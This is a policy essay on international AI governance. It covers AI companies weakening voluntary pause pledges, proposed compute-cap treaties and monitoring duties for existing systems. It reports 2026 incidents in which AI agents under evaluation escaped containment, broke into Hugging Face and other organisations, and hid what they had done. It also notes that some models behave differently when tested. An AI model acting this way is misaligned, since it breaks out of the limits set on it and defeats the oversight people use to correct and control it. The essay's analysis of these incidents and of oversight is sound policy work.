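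The grades depend heavily on judgement. Reviewers chose how to weigh the indicators within each area, and the institute had to assume that the companies' statements were true. The institute also campaigns on AI risk, and one indicator records whether a company endorsed a call it organised in 2025 to prohibit the development of superintelligence for the time being. A company could reject that call and still control its models well. The index is more persuasive on matters that outsiders can check in published documents, such as changes to a company's policy.

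According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if a system approached a danger line. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) summarises the concern that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have put a lasting alternative in place.

### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

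Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that the original policy defined levels of capability, listed the safeguards required at each level and committed the company to pause, meaning that it would not train or deploy a model until it had adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did.

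Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, replaced that commitment with promises that depend on competitors. They concern "highly capable" models, roughly those able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Anthropic promises to delay such a model in two situations:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
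- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Anthropic's commitment to delay does not cover the case that matters most in a race, where a competitor is close behind and careless. Anthropic also decides for itself which situation it is in, and admits that it will often lack enough information to be certain.

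Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain if all developers held back but no one gains by holding back alone. If a careful developer paused while others continued, the company argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its chance to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports.

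This reasoning suits a company that earns its money by continuing development, but it may still be right. If it is right, it supports a treaty, because a rule binding all competitors would remove the reason for dropping the pledge. Anthropic itself writes that third parties should probably govern all leading developers, and that countries should harmonise their rules to avoid a race to the bottom.

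The new policy also requires Anthropic to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and to seek outside review of these reports. Since April, the trust that helps oversee the company has been able to request such reviews and approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's version history (2026), which also clarifies that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic has basically given up hard commitments and will rely on arguments it finds reasonable. But he also credits the earlier policy with prompting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own, and with influencing laws in California and New York. That supports the view that soft law can lead to binding law, even if the company that set the example later loosens its rules.

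Anthropic had adjusted its rules before, in October 2024, when it reviewed its first year under the policy. It listed several lapses, including a round of tests completed three days late. It judged the risk minimal and extended the interval between tests from three months to six. The delay was trivial, and the company deserves credit for publishing it. But the same organisation had written the rule, broken it, assessed the breach and relaxed the rule. A state normally cannot change its obligations under a treaty without the other parties' agreement.

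### Who noticed the incidents of 2026, and when

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), OpenAI did not detect the breach for days and the FBI became involved. Hugging Face noticed and contained the intrusion, and announced it on 16 July, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source on 20 July. It confirmed this publicly the next day, as 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* records.

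The disclosed damage was limited. Scientific American, citing Hugging Face's own account, reports that the intruder reached several credentials and a small set of internal datasets. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* adds that Hugging Face found no changes to its public models or software, and that the only customer content involved was five datasets.

For a treaty, the order of events matters more than the damage. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, and OpenAI took nine days from its start to connect it with its own agents. A duty to report any loss of control within 24 hours of discovering it would therefore have allowed OpenAI to go more than a week without reporting. A duty to monitor the agents would have covered the earlier failure to notice what they were doing. Hugging Face also had the staff and skill to find an intruder in its computers,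 which many hospitals and local authorities lack.

An earlier incident, on 18 June 2026, affected Australia's portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government was not told until 10 September, 84 days later, when the Hugging Face intrusion had already been public for eight weeks. Such a delay can happen because a developer fails to notice an event, which calls for better monitoring, or because it notices and doesn't tell anyone, which calls for a deadline. An incident notification clause therefore needs to require developers to report the date of discovery as well as the date of the event.

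Anthropic, Meta and Google have also disclosed incidents. On 30 July Anthropic announced that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured security tests going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). It disclosed a fourth incident in September. Anthropic's first announcement came nine days after OpenAI's, which suggests that one company's admission may prompt others to search their own records, though the dates alone cannot prove it.

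If that is what happened, the number of known incidents depends partly on how hard companies look. A company that searches carefully and publishes what it finds will appear more dangerous than one that doesn't search. Penalties based only on the number of reported incidents would therefore punish the more careful company. A treaty could instead penalise companies for failing to keep records or report on time.

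### The UN panel's brief on loss of control

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, has 40 experts from all regions. In a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, before the Hugging Face intrusion, the panel warned that safety tools often depend on limited testing data that companies choose to disclose, according to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*. On 21 September, the panel published an unedited advance version of a brief on the intrusion.

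The panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. This definition is close to the EU's and much broader than the International AI Safety Report's, so the Hugging Face intrusion could count as loss of control even though people stopped it.

Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, says in the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that three conditions researchers had long warned about came together in a real system: a goal that conflicts with what people intended, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it. The panel concludes that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people can reliably control AI agents, particularly as the agents become more capable and harder to monitor.

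The press release gives two explanations of what went wrong, and both could apply to the same event. One is that people neglected basic cybersecurity. The other, more serious explanation is that current training methods can produce agents with goals of their own, which knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. If the problem is mainly poor security, a treaty could require companies to meet standards that security engineers already understand. If the problem is the training methods, an agent might learn to plan around those standards, and inspectors would need to examine the model as well as the building and network around it.

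The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* gives no estimate of how likely a severe loss of control is, or when it might happen. It reviews practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that governments might adapt, but makes no recommendations. Its caution about the future probably deserves more weight than the press release's claim that the traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling", since a single well-studied event cannot establish so broad a claim.

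The panel's most useful point for treaty drafters is that no company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every emerging pattern. OpenAI's records cover its own agents, and Australia learns only about events that affect Australians. An agency that received reports from all parties could compare them. The panel cannot do this merely by publishing briefs. For this one, it relied on the two companies' disclosures, wider research and an independent investigation by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models.

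### Pauses, outside evaluators and the White House Accord

OpenAI also paused or delayed work several times in 2026, though no law required it to. It announced on 18 August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI writes in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. After a further incident on 20 September, it said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

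Anthropic also paused some of its work, six months after dropping its pledge to pause. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, reports that the company halted security tests run by outside groups and suspended higher-risk parts of its training for several weeks. A company may therefore pause without having promised to, and dropping a pledge doesn't prove that its conduct will get worse.

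These pauses probably put the companies at a disadvantage, since each one gave competitors time to catch up. They are therefore better evidence of good faith than a statement of principle would be. But the companies chose when to begin, what to include and when to resume. OpenAI said it would restart training once it was confident in its additional safeguards, and no outside body had to agree. A shareholder or rival might judge the same facts differently, and the company itself might judge them differently next time.

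In an essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate the pace of progress, and for global cooperation. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators regardless of what other companies did, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match that commitment. Companies also endorsed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Evaluators inside a company could see things that Wang and colleagues could not find in public documents. Their value as a check depends on whether they may publish unfavourable findings and whether the company can dismiss them.

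In the first half of the year, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that every such proposal would take effect only if several leading companies, in countries including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on identical and verifiable terms. None of the companies offered to stop first. They also didn't specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it, or who would decide, all of which treaty negotiators would have to settle.

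On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. An auditor would improve on the 2023 commitments, which had no monitoring mechanism. But the accord has no penalties, so a company that ignored its auditor would face only embarrassment and perhaps political pressure. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, four of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index, have not signed it.

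### Why voluntary conduct is a poor guide to binding rules

The evidence doesn't establish that companies that break voluntary commitments would keep binding ones. Wang and colleagues observe that many AI policies are so recent that there is little evidence on whether voluntary or mandatory rules work better. McNamara and colleagues did not compare the code they studied with a rule that carried a penalty.

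Companies also choose which voluntary commitments to accept. The first seven companies to sign the White House commitments met 69 per cent of the indicators on average, compared with 45 per cent for the eight that signed two months later. Both groups were scored more than 15 months after signing, so Wang and colleagues suspect the first group's ordinary business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the commitments may have changed little, even at companies with high scores. The scores also provide little evidence about companies that would join only if compelled, and a treaty would have to bind those companies too.

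A fine gives a company a reason to comply, and a rule that also binds its rivals weakens the argument Anthropic gave for dropping its pledge. But a fine also gives the company's lawyers a reason to advise silence. Anthropic might not have published its list of lapses in 2024 if each one had carried a penalty, and the disclosures of July 2026 might have been slower and shorter. Aviation authorities partly address this problem by protecting people who report mistakes promptly. AI companies may respond to similar protection, but their conduct under voluntary promises cannot show whether they would.

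The larger gap is that nearly all of this evidence is about companies, whereas a treaty would place its duties on states. A state would have to punish its own leading companies when they broke the rules, perhaps while a rival state's companies were catching up. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to suspend a model, Fable 5, within days of its release, citing national security. A government can evidently act quickly against a leading developer when it sees a threat to its own interests. Companies' records cannot show whether it would do the same because a foreign inspector had reported a failed shutdown test.

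## Draft treaties that would limit the building of more capable AI

A few private authors have drafted complete treaties that would oblige states to restrain their own leading AI developers. The drafts would limit AI mainly by capping the computation anyone may use to train a model. They have no legal force, but they specify the numbers, voting rules and penalties that a declaration can leave out.

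### A compute cap without inspectors

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) has fourteen short articles. It would require states to prohibit the development, possession and use, civilian or military, of any system trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Developers using between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP would have to show that they followed safeguards such as security rules and outside audits. GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023, already exceeded the upper limit. Its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, according to *Summary*, a 2026 guide by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to its own draft agreement. GPT-4 would have become illegal because the ban covered possession and use as well as development.

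The compute cap treaty would also require each state to test regularly whether it could halt a training run at the limit or cut off access to a dangerous model. Each state would report its own large concentrations of AI hardware, and states would later negotiate "in good faith" over an agency that might check those reports. Miotti set no penalty for a breach. The treaty would take effect once any two states ratified it, even if neither had an AI industry.

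### An agreement run by Washington and Beijing

In November 2025, MIRI published a much fuller text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which has fifteen articles with commentary on each. It appeared again in July 2026 in the conference proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. An earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with present methods would lead to human extinction. The earlier version's drafters wrote that they were "not well-versed in international law".

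Under Article I, a party must not develop superintelligence, must prevent anyone in its jurisdiction from doing so, and must not permit work that "materially advance[s]" towards it. It must also assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against such work in states outside the agreement. The drafters want to stop development before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research.

The wording of Article I changed from "shall not develop" in the earlier version to "does not develop" in the later one. This matters legally because lawyers normally use "shall" to mark a binding duty, and governments often avoid the word in documents that they don't want to be binding. Other articles of the later text keep "shall", so the drafters probably didn't mean to weaken the duty, but negotiators should put the word back.

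The larger change is in who governs. The earlier version created an International Superintelligence Agency in which every party had a vote. The later version gives power to an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China. A Coalition Technical Body works under the council.

| Matter | Earlier version | November 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | 15 seats: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China, who may admit others |
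| Decisions | Mostly by majority | By consensus; each member can veto the technical body |
| Budget | All parties pay | Council members pay |
| Medium-sized training runs | Advance report; 30 days' silence counts as approval unless the agency extends the review | Written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Information about declared runs | Confidential unless the agency finds a violation | Shared with the United States and China |
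| Short-notice inspection of a suspected site | Majority of the Council | Consensus of the Council |
| Moving AI chips | Advance notice, so that the agency can observe | Advance notice and approval |

Consensus lets the United States and China each block an inspection of its own territory. If American intelligence found signs of a hidden data centre in China, China could refuse an inspection. Under the earlier version, eight of the fifteen council members could have ordered one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* partly makes up for this by having the two countries run independent verification efforts, each drawing on its own intelligence services and on everything the technical body learns. It also protects whistleblowers, who could claim asylum in other member states. These measures might reveal a violation, but they could not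 force a country to admit inspectors.

The drafters had reasons for the change. *If Anyone Builds It* acknowledges that a strong central agency requires more trust between the parties, and that governments might doubt its independence from its most powerful members. A council of two is probably easier for Washington and Beijing to accept. It is worse for other states, because the two can amend the agreement by themselves and their amendments bind every party. A state can consent to this procedure when it joins, but its parliament would be accepting future duties that it could not vote on.

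### Which training the agreement would permit

Article IV of MIRI's agreement sets rules for training runs according to how much computation they use. Anyone may train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP without permission. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer's state must report the plan beforehand, with the code, access to the data and an estimate of the total computation. The developer may use only techniques on an approved list, and the technical body can pause the run if it sees worrying abilities. Training above 10^24 FLOP is illegal, although the technical body can make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving vehicles.

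A company in France or India would therefore need written consent from an American and a Chinese official for a medium-sized training run. The inspectors aren't allowed to take data away, but Article IV doesn't limit their grounds for refusing consent. Each power could also veto runs by the other's companies to gain a commercial advantage.

The limit of 10^24 FLOP is a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model needs stricter duties. Developers used more than this to train several well-known models of 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* puts DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. The drafters would rather limit what a system can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it, so they set the compute limit low enough to leave a margin for error.

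A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of models that already exist when the agreement takes effect. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and developers had published the weights of many of them. The drafters concluded that governments could not stop people from using these models but could stop large modifications. The limit applies to each run, and the text has no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model, so a developer could split one large modification into many small ones, each below the 10^22 FLOP reporting threshold.

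Critics of training thresholds object that a model can become more capable after training, as users find better instructions, connect it to tools or let it compute for longer before it answers. The agreement's definition of training leaves out methods such as prompting, which do not alter the model's weights. The drafters partly anticipate the objection. Article XIII lets the technical body test models trained under the agreement and use the results to revise the limits, and the commentary on Article VIII extends the research restrictions to better ways of running models. The drafters still name gains after training as a weakness, citing OpenAI's o-series, which became more capable by doing more computation when answering.

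### How the threshold and the size of a cluster fit together

To prevent people from exceeding the limit on training in private, Article V requires each party to move every cluster of more than 16 "H100-equivalents" into declared facilities within 120 days. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners keep their chips and can use them remotely. Each party must update its register of clusters every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips.

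The drafters chose 16 chips by working out how long an unmonitored cluster would take to reach each limit:

> time = threshold ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that training achieves. The drafters assume that this share is half and that training uses 8-bit numbers. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. Sixteen H100s would therefore reach the lower limit in 10^22 ÷ (16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5), or about 631,000 seconds, which is 7.3 days. The upper limit is a hundred times higher and would take two years. Both times double with 16-bit numbers.

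The table applies the same formula to larger clusters and to the limit on modifying existing models. The last column gives the drafters' view of how hard it would be to find a site of each size.

| H100 chips | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^23 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Finding the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years | Difficult |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 12 days | Unclear |
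| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | Easy |

Large clusters often use less than half of their top speed, so real runs would take somewhat longer than these estimates. A group with 16 chips would need two years to train a forbidden new model, which is a real obstacle. But it could reach the limit on modifying an existing model in 73 days without ever owning a cluster it had to declare. And a hidden site with 1,000 chips, which the drafters are not sure anyone could find, would pass the upper limit in 12 days.

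Article X gives a state 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site after the Council approves the visit. A hidden site with 10,000 chips could nearly finish a forbidden run in that time. At the largest declared sites, a forbidden run would take less than three hours, so occasional visits could not prevent one. Article VII therefore requires continuous monitoring of declared chips. The technical body would choose the monitoring methods, and operators would have to switch off any chips that nobody can adequately check.

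### Chip factories and states outside the agreement

New chips would soon make the first register useless, so Article VI extends monitoring to their production. The supply chain has few suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors for AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines TSMC needs to produce them. If the technical body cannot track a factory's output, the factory must stop making AI chips. A paragraph added since the earlier version also lets the Council cap the number of AI chips made each year, so that no state can build up a stock before leaving the treaty.

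Taiwan complicates any such clause because China would object to it joining as a state. Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the drafters suggest something similar. China's own chip industry is another difficulty, which the later text mentions as a caveat to the claim that the supply chain is narrow.

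Parties would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment to make them, to states that stay out. They would also need authorisation to sell those states other chips made by 28-nanometre or finer processes, including the processors in ordinary phones. Companies in these states could still rent monitored chips over the internet. A party can normally buy AI chips from other parties, which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes as an incentive to join. The incentive is strong for a country without a chip industry. Under the same rules, a non-member that had never tried to build advanced AI could need approval for its imports of everyday electronics from a body in which it had no vote.

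### How better algorithms erode a fixed limit

A limit in FLOP restrains ability only as long as the computation needed for a given ability stays the same, and researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with less. If the computation needed falls by a factor *r* each year, a system that needs *C* FLOP today will need *C* ÷ *r*^*t* after *t* years.

MIRI's agreement relies on an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, which comes from a paper on language models that Ho and colleagues published in March 2024. At that rate, a system that now needs 10^24 FLOP to train would need a ninth of that after two years, about 1.1 × 10^23, and the unmonitored 16-chip cluster could train it in 81 days instead of two years. For training on an unmonitored cluster to still take at least two years, inspectors would have to monitor every cluster of two chips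 or more.

If the computation needed to train the same system fell sixteenfold each year, after two years it would be 1/256 of its original level, or about 4 × 10^21 FLOP. Sixteen chips could then train the system in under three days, and the run would be too small to require reporting. To compensate, the limit on unmonitored hardware would have to drop to a sixteenth of one chip. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer computers, so inspectors would in effect have to monitor people's homes. Even if the computation fell only threefold each year, the limit would have to fall to the level of a good home computer in about three and a half years.

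The true rate is uncertain, and the threefold estimate is dated. Ho and colleagues' paper came out before OpenAI's o-series, so the estimate cannot include any savings from the methods behind those models. AI systems that do part of the research could also raise the rate. Sixteenfold is a deliberately fast case, not a forecast. A treaty would need a new estimate before negotiators set its limits, and a schedule for lowering them.

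An average also hides sudden jumps. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. The drafters worry most about another such advance because it might give inspectors little warning. Under Article III, the head of the technical body can change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. Either power could therefore restore the old limit by withholding approval.

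### Banning research

Because a fixed limit erodes, MIRI's agreement also restricts the research that erodes it. Article VIII covers four kinds of work:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to build
- ways of training across scattered sites, which would escape monitoring
- better manufacturing of AI chips
- faster or more efficient chip designs

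The technical body would sort this work into research that states must monitor and research that they must prohibit. Parties may not allow anyone to fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Under Article IX, each party must punish violations severely enough to deter them. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track their job changes and place auditors inside organisations.

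Many scientists would object that this criminalises the sharing of ideas. The drafters agree that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but argue that the rest of the agreement can't work without it. If governments capped only computation, better algorithms would still let developers build more capable AI within the cap. Research on particular uses, such as diagnosing disease or discovering drugs, would remain legal as long as it didn't advance AI's general abilities.

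The condition is hard to apply. A chemist who finds a cheaper way to train a model of proteins may have found a cheaper way to train other kinds of AI. Safety research raises the same problem. Researchers developed training from human feedback partly to make AI follow people's intentions, but it also made language models much more useful. The drafters would have officials rule on such cases, and they cite American law on nuclear secrets, which treats certain information as classified from the moment someone thinks of it. Courts have not settled whether that doctrine is compatible with free speech. In 1979 the US government sued to stop a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide it.

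Enforcement would depend on how many people had to be watched. The drafters estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have basic training in the field. Governments could plausibly keep track of the companies' technical staff, but not of everyone with basic training. The drafters admit that a few people with ordinary computers might pursue a different approach to AI unnoticed.

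Governments could also abuse these powers. A state that already monitors its citizens would gain an internationally approved reason to question scientists and follow their careers. The drafters accept this risk but think the present course is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. Their comparison depends on the prediction that superintelligence is near. Someone who doubts that prediction would see certain harm to research in exchange for an uncertain benefit.

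### From a complaint to an air strike

Under Article XI, a party that suspects another of cheating would first send it a question. The other party must acknowledge the question within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, order the violator to give up hardware or call for sanctions. The United States and China could each block a finding against themselves, so in practice only the other members would face these penalties.

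Article XII, the draft's most far-reaching clause, lets a party take "Protective Actions" if it has "credible evidence" that anyone, inside or outside the agreement, is trying to build superintelligence. These actions include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. They must be necessary, proportionate and normally a last resort, and the party must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop. The party doesn't need the Council's permission, but the Council reviews the action afterwards. The other parties promise not to retaliate if the action met the article's conditions.

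Permitting such attacks could start a war. Governments can interpret the same evidence differently, and permitted training may look to outsiders like a forbidden run. The drafters' commentary cites the sabotage of Iran's centrifuges and the June 2025 air strikes on its nuclear sites as precedents, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with, while the United States and China both do. A promise made years earlier not to treat a strike as provocation would probably do little to restrain either country once it was attacked.

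The clause also has a legal problem because it relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers doubt that this right covers a threat that is still developing, and a training run is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. Obligations under the Charter prevail over those in other treaties, so although the parties could agree among themselves to tolerate strikes, they could not remove the Charter's protection from a state that never joined.

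*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* replies that states will act against a mortal threat whether or not a treaty allows it. It argues that writing down the conditions for an attack makes the threat clearer to anyone tempted to cheat and makes abuse easier to identify. The point about abuse is more convincing, since an attacker would at least have to explain itself in public. But an attacker that sat on the Council could block any finding that it had gone too far.

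### Changing the agreement and leaving it

The Council can amend the agreement at any time, while other parties can only suggest changes. All parties meet to review it every three years, whereas Miotti proposed meetings at least once a year. If the computation needed for a given ability fell to a third of its level each year, it would fall to 1/27 between reviews, so the limits would depend almost entirely on the technical body and the Council in the meantime.

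The agreement has no end date, and its articles contain no test for lifting the limits. The commentary suggests some conditions, including a track record of several years in solving problems in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The drafters think this might take decades. They concede that a pause of about five years could reduce the risk substantially, but they prefer a long agreement that leaders could later shorten. Governments would give up much economic benefit in the meantime, and they might prefer an expiry date that forced them to review the evidence.

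A party can leave on the same grounds as under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but must give 12 months' notice instead of three. Miotti's draft required six months. During the notice period, the departing state must hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or permanently disable them, and it remains subject to Protective Actions after it leaves. The drafters found no earlier treaty with comparable conditions. A state leaving to build superintelligence would have little reason to comply, because its largest data centres could pass the training limit in an afternoon. For governments that want stronger safeguards, the commentary suggests giving each power switches that could permanently disable the other's chips, or moving important data centres to third countries.

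The text's fifteen articles also omit the usual clauses on how many ratifications would bring the treaty into force and whether parties may make reservations.

### Systems newer than the draft

The drafters do not expect governments to accept all this at once. MIRI describes a gradual path in which the United States and China first jointly promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then set up direct lines between senior officials and notify each other of large training runs, and only later negotiate limits and test ways of checking compliance.

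The longer these steps take, the less adequate the agreement may become. The drafters believed that it would be technically sufficient "if implemented today", and the abstract published in July 2026 repeats the phrase, but their assessment rests on the models of 2025. In August of that year, they saw no obvious sign that running existing systems could substantially advance the creation of superintelligence, so they were willing to let people keep using them. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during an evaluation, and a limit on new training would not have stopped them.

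If the agreement took effect now, its training limits would leave all existing models in use, including models much stronger than any the drafters had examined. Companies would also have a reason to finish their largest training runs while governments were still negotiating. Lowering the threshold would not help, because it applies only to training. The drafters warned that checking what people were using AI for would become harder the longer governments waited, and might become impossible. Negotiators using the text today would have to add rules for running the strongest existing models.

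## Proposed obligations for AI systems that already exist

A treaty could require states to control how companies run existing AI systems. It could set six duties: testing systems and having them independently audited, securing the model weights, keeping human authority to stop a system, limiting what it may do on its own, reporting incidents, and responding jointly to emergencies. The indented clauses below are illustrations, not quotations from any draft, and their numbers are placeholders.

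### Deciding which systems to cover

Once a system exists, people can test its abilities instead of guessing at them from its training computation, so a capability threshold becomes practical. An annex to the treaty would name an ability, such as breaking into a well-defended network without human help. It would also set the test conditions, including the tools the system may use, the number of attempts and the success rate that meets the threshold. A system that reached that rate would become a listed system, and the treaty's duties would apply to every copy of it.

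A short test can easily miss a rare ability. Suppose a system completes an attack once in every 50 attempts on average. A test of 20 independent attempts has a 67 per cent chance of recording no successes (0.98^20), and a test of 100 attempts still has a 13 per cent chance. If an operator ran thousands of copies, the same attack could succeed every day.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites Luca Righetti's argument that a model which fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer biology questions correctly without being able to help a novice make a weapon. Failing a test is now weaker evidence of safety, because leading models often recognise tests and some behave differently in them. A treaty could therefore list a system after it passes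 a single test but require much more evidence before removing it.

Liu Chong, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state-linked think tank, argues for graded levels of risk and response instead of fixed thresholds. With a single threshold, a developer just below it has no obligations and has a reason to appear to stay below it. A government facing a minor breach must also choose between a drastic response and none. Grading avoids both problems, and some Western proposals use it too. Scholefield and colleagues describe one with a "tolerable" level of risk, above which only an international laboratory could develop models, and an "unacceptable" level, above which nobody could until adequate controls existed.

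But graded levels need lines between them, and governments may argue about which level applies while an incident is getting worse. The parties could prevent some of this by attaching observable evidence and a minimum response to each level:

| Level | Evidence | Minimum response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system reaches a test score in the annex | Licence and regular audits |
| 2 | The system breaks a limit, but its operator stops it within 15 minutes | Notice to affected states; the operator switches off the function involved until a new test |
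| 3 | The operator cannot stop it within 15 minutes, or someone has stolen the weights | Halt of all known copies; joint emergency response |

Governments could do more than the minimum but not less. This keeps most of what Liu wants while giving other states something definite to check.

### Testing and independent audit

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty is the most detailed proposal for audits. Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, proposed it in Time magazine in 2024, and Scholefield and colleagues set out its provisions in 2025. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set a training threshold and revise it as algorithms improved. The institutes or other public bodies would test every model above the threshold periodically during development. The testers would have access to each model's answers and its inner workings, such as its weights.

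Accredited private firms could audit the developer's security, management and "safety culture". The last idea comes from the nuclear industry, where inspectors read the procedures and also interview staff about their attitudes to risk. If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the state would have to ensure that the developer paused work on it. The paper's abstract gives the institutes "authority to pause development", but its recommendations make states responsible for enforcing the pause, which fits international law better.

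The pause applies to development, so a system already in use needs a further clause:

> Each State party shall ensure that a public safety institute tests every listed system on its territory before first use, every 90 days afterwards, and within seven days of any further training or connection to new tools. Observers from two other parties shall attend. If the system exceeds a risk limit in Annex B, the State party shall halt it within 24 hours.

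The state where the system runs has this duty. Other parties could observe whether the test took place on time, its results, and when the system stopped.

They might still distrust the institute, which belongs to a government that may want its own companies to succeed. Scholefield and colleagues expect institutes to recognise one another's results, because security rules may prevent them from testing foreign models closely. Observers would be a compromise, as they could choose some test questions without taking the weights home. China would also have to decide which organisation would act for it. According to Scholefield and colleagues, it had no official national institute in early 2025, although five Chinese organisations together did similar work.

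The parties would also have to decide who must prove what. Righetti wants tests convincing enough that policymakers would accept a pause, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon. Miotti and his co-author Akash Wasil would require developers to show that a system is safe. A developer can do this with a "safety case", a structured argument that identifies hazards and gives evidence that the remaining risk is below a limit.

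American nuclear regulators set such a limit at one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years. Engineers can estimate whether a reactor meets it partly because they know how often pumps and valves fail. Nobody has comparable data on how often AI systems pursue the wrong goal, so a number in Annex B could look much more precise than the evidence supports.

### Certification, a convention and an agency

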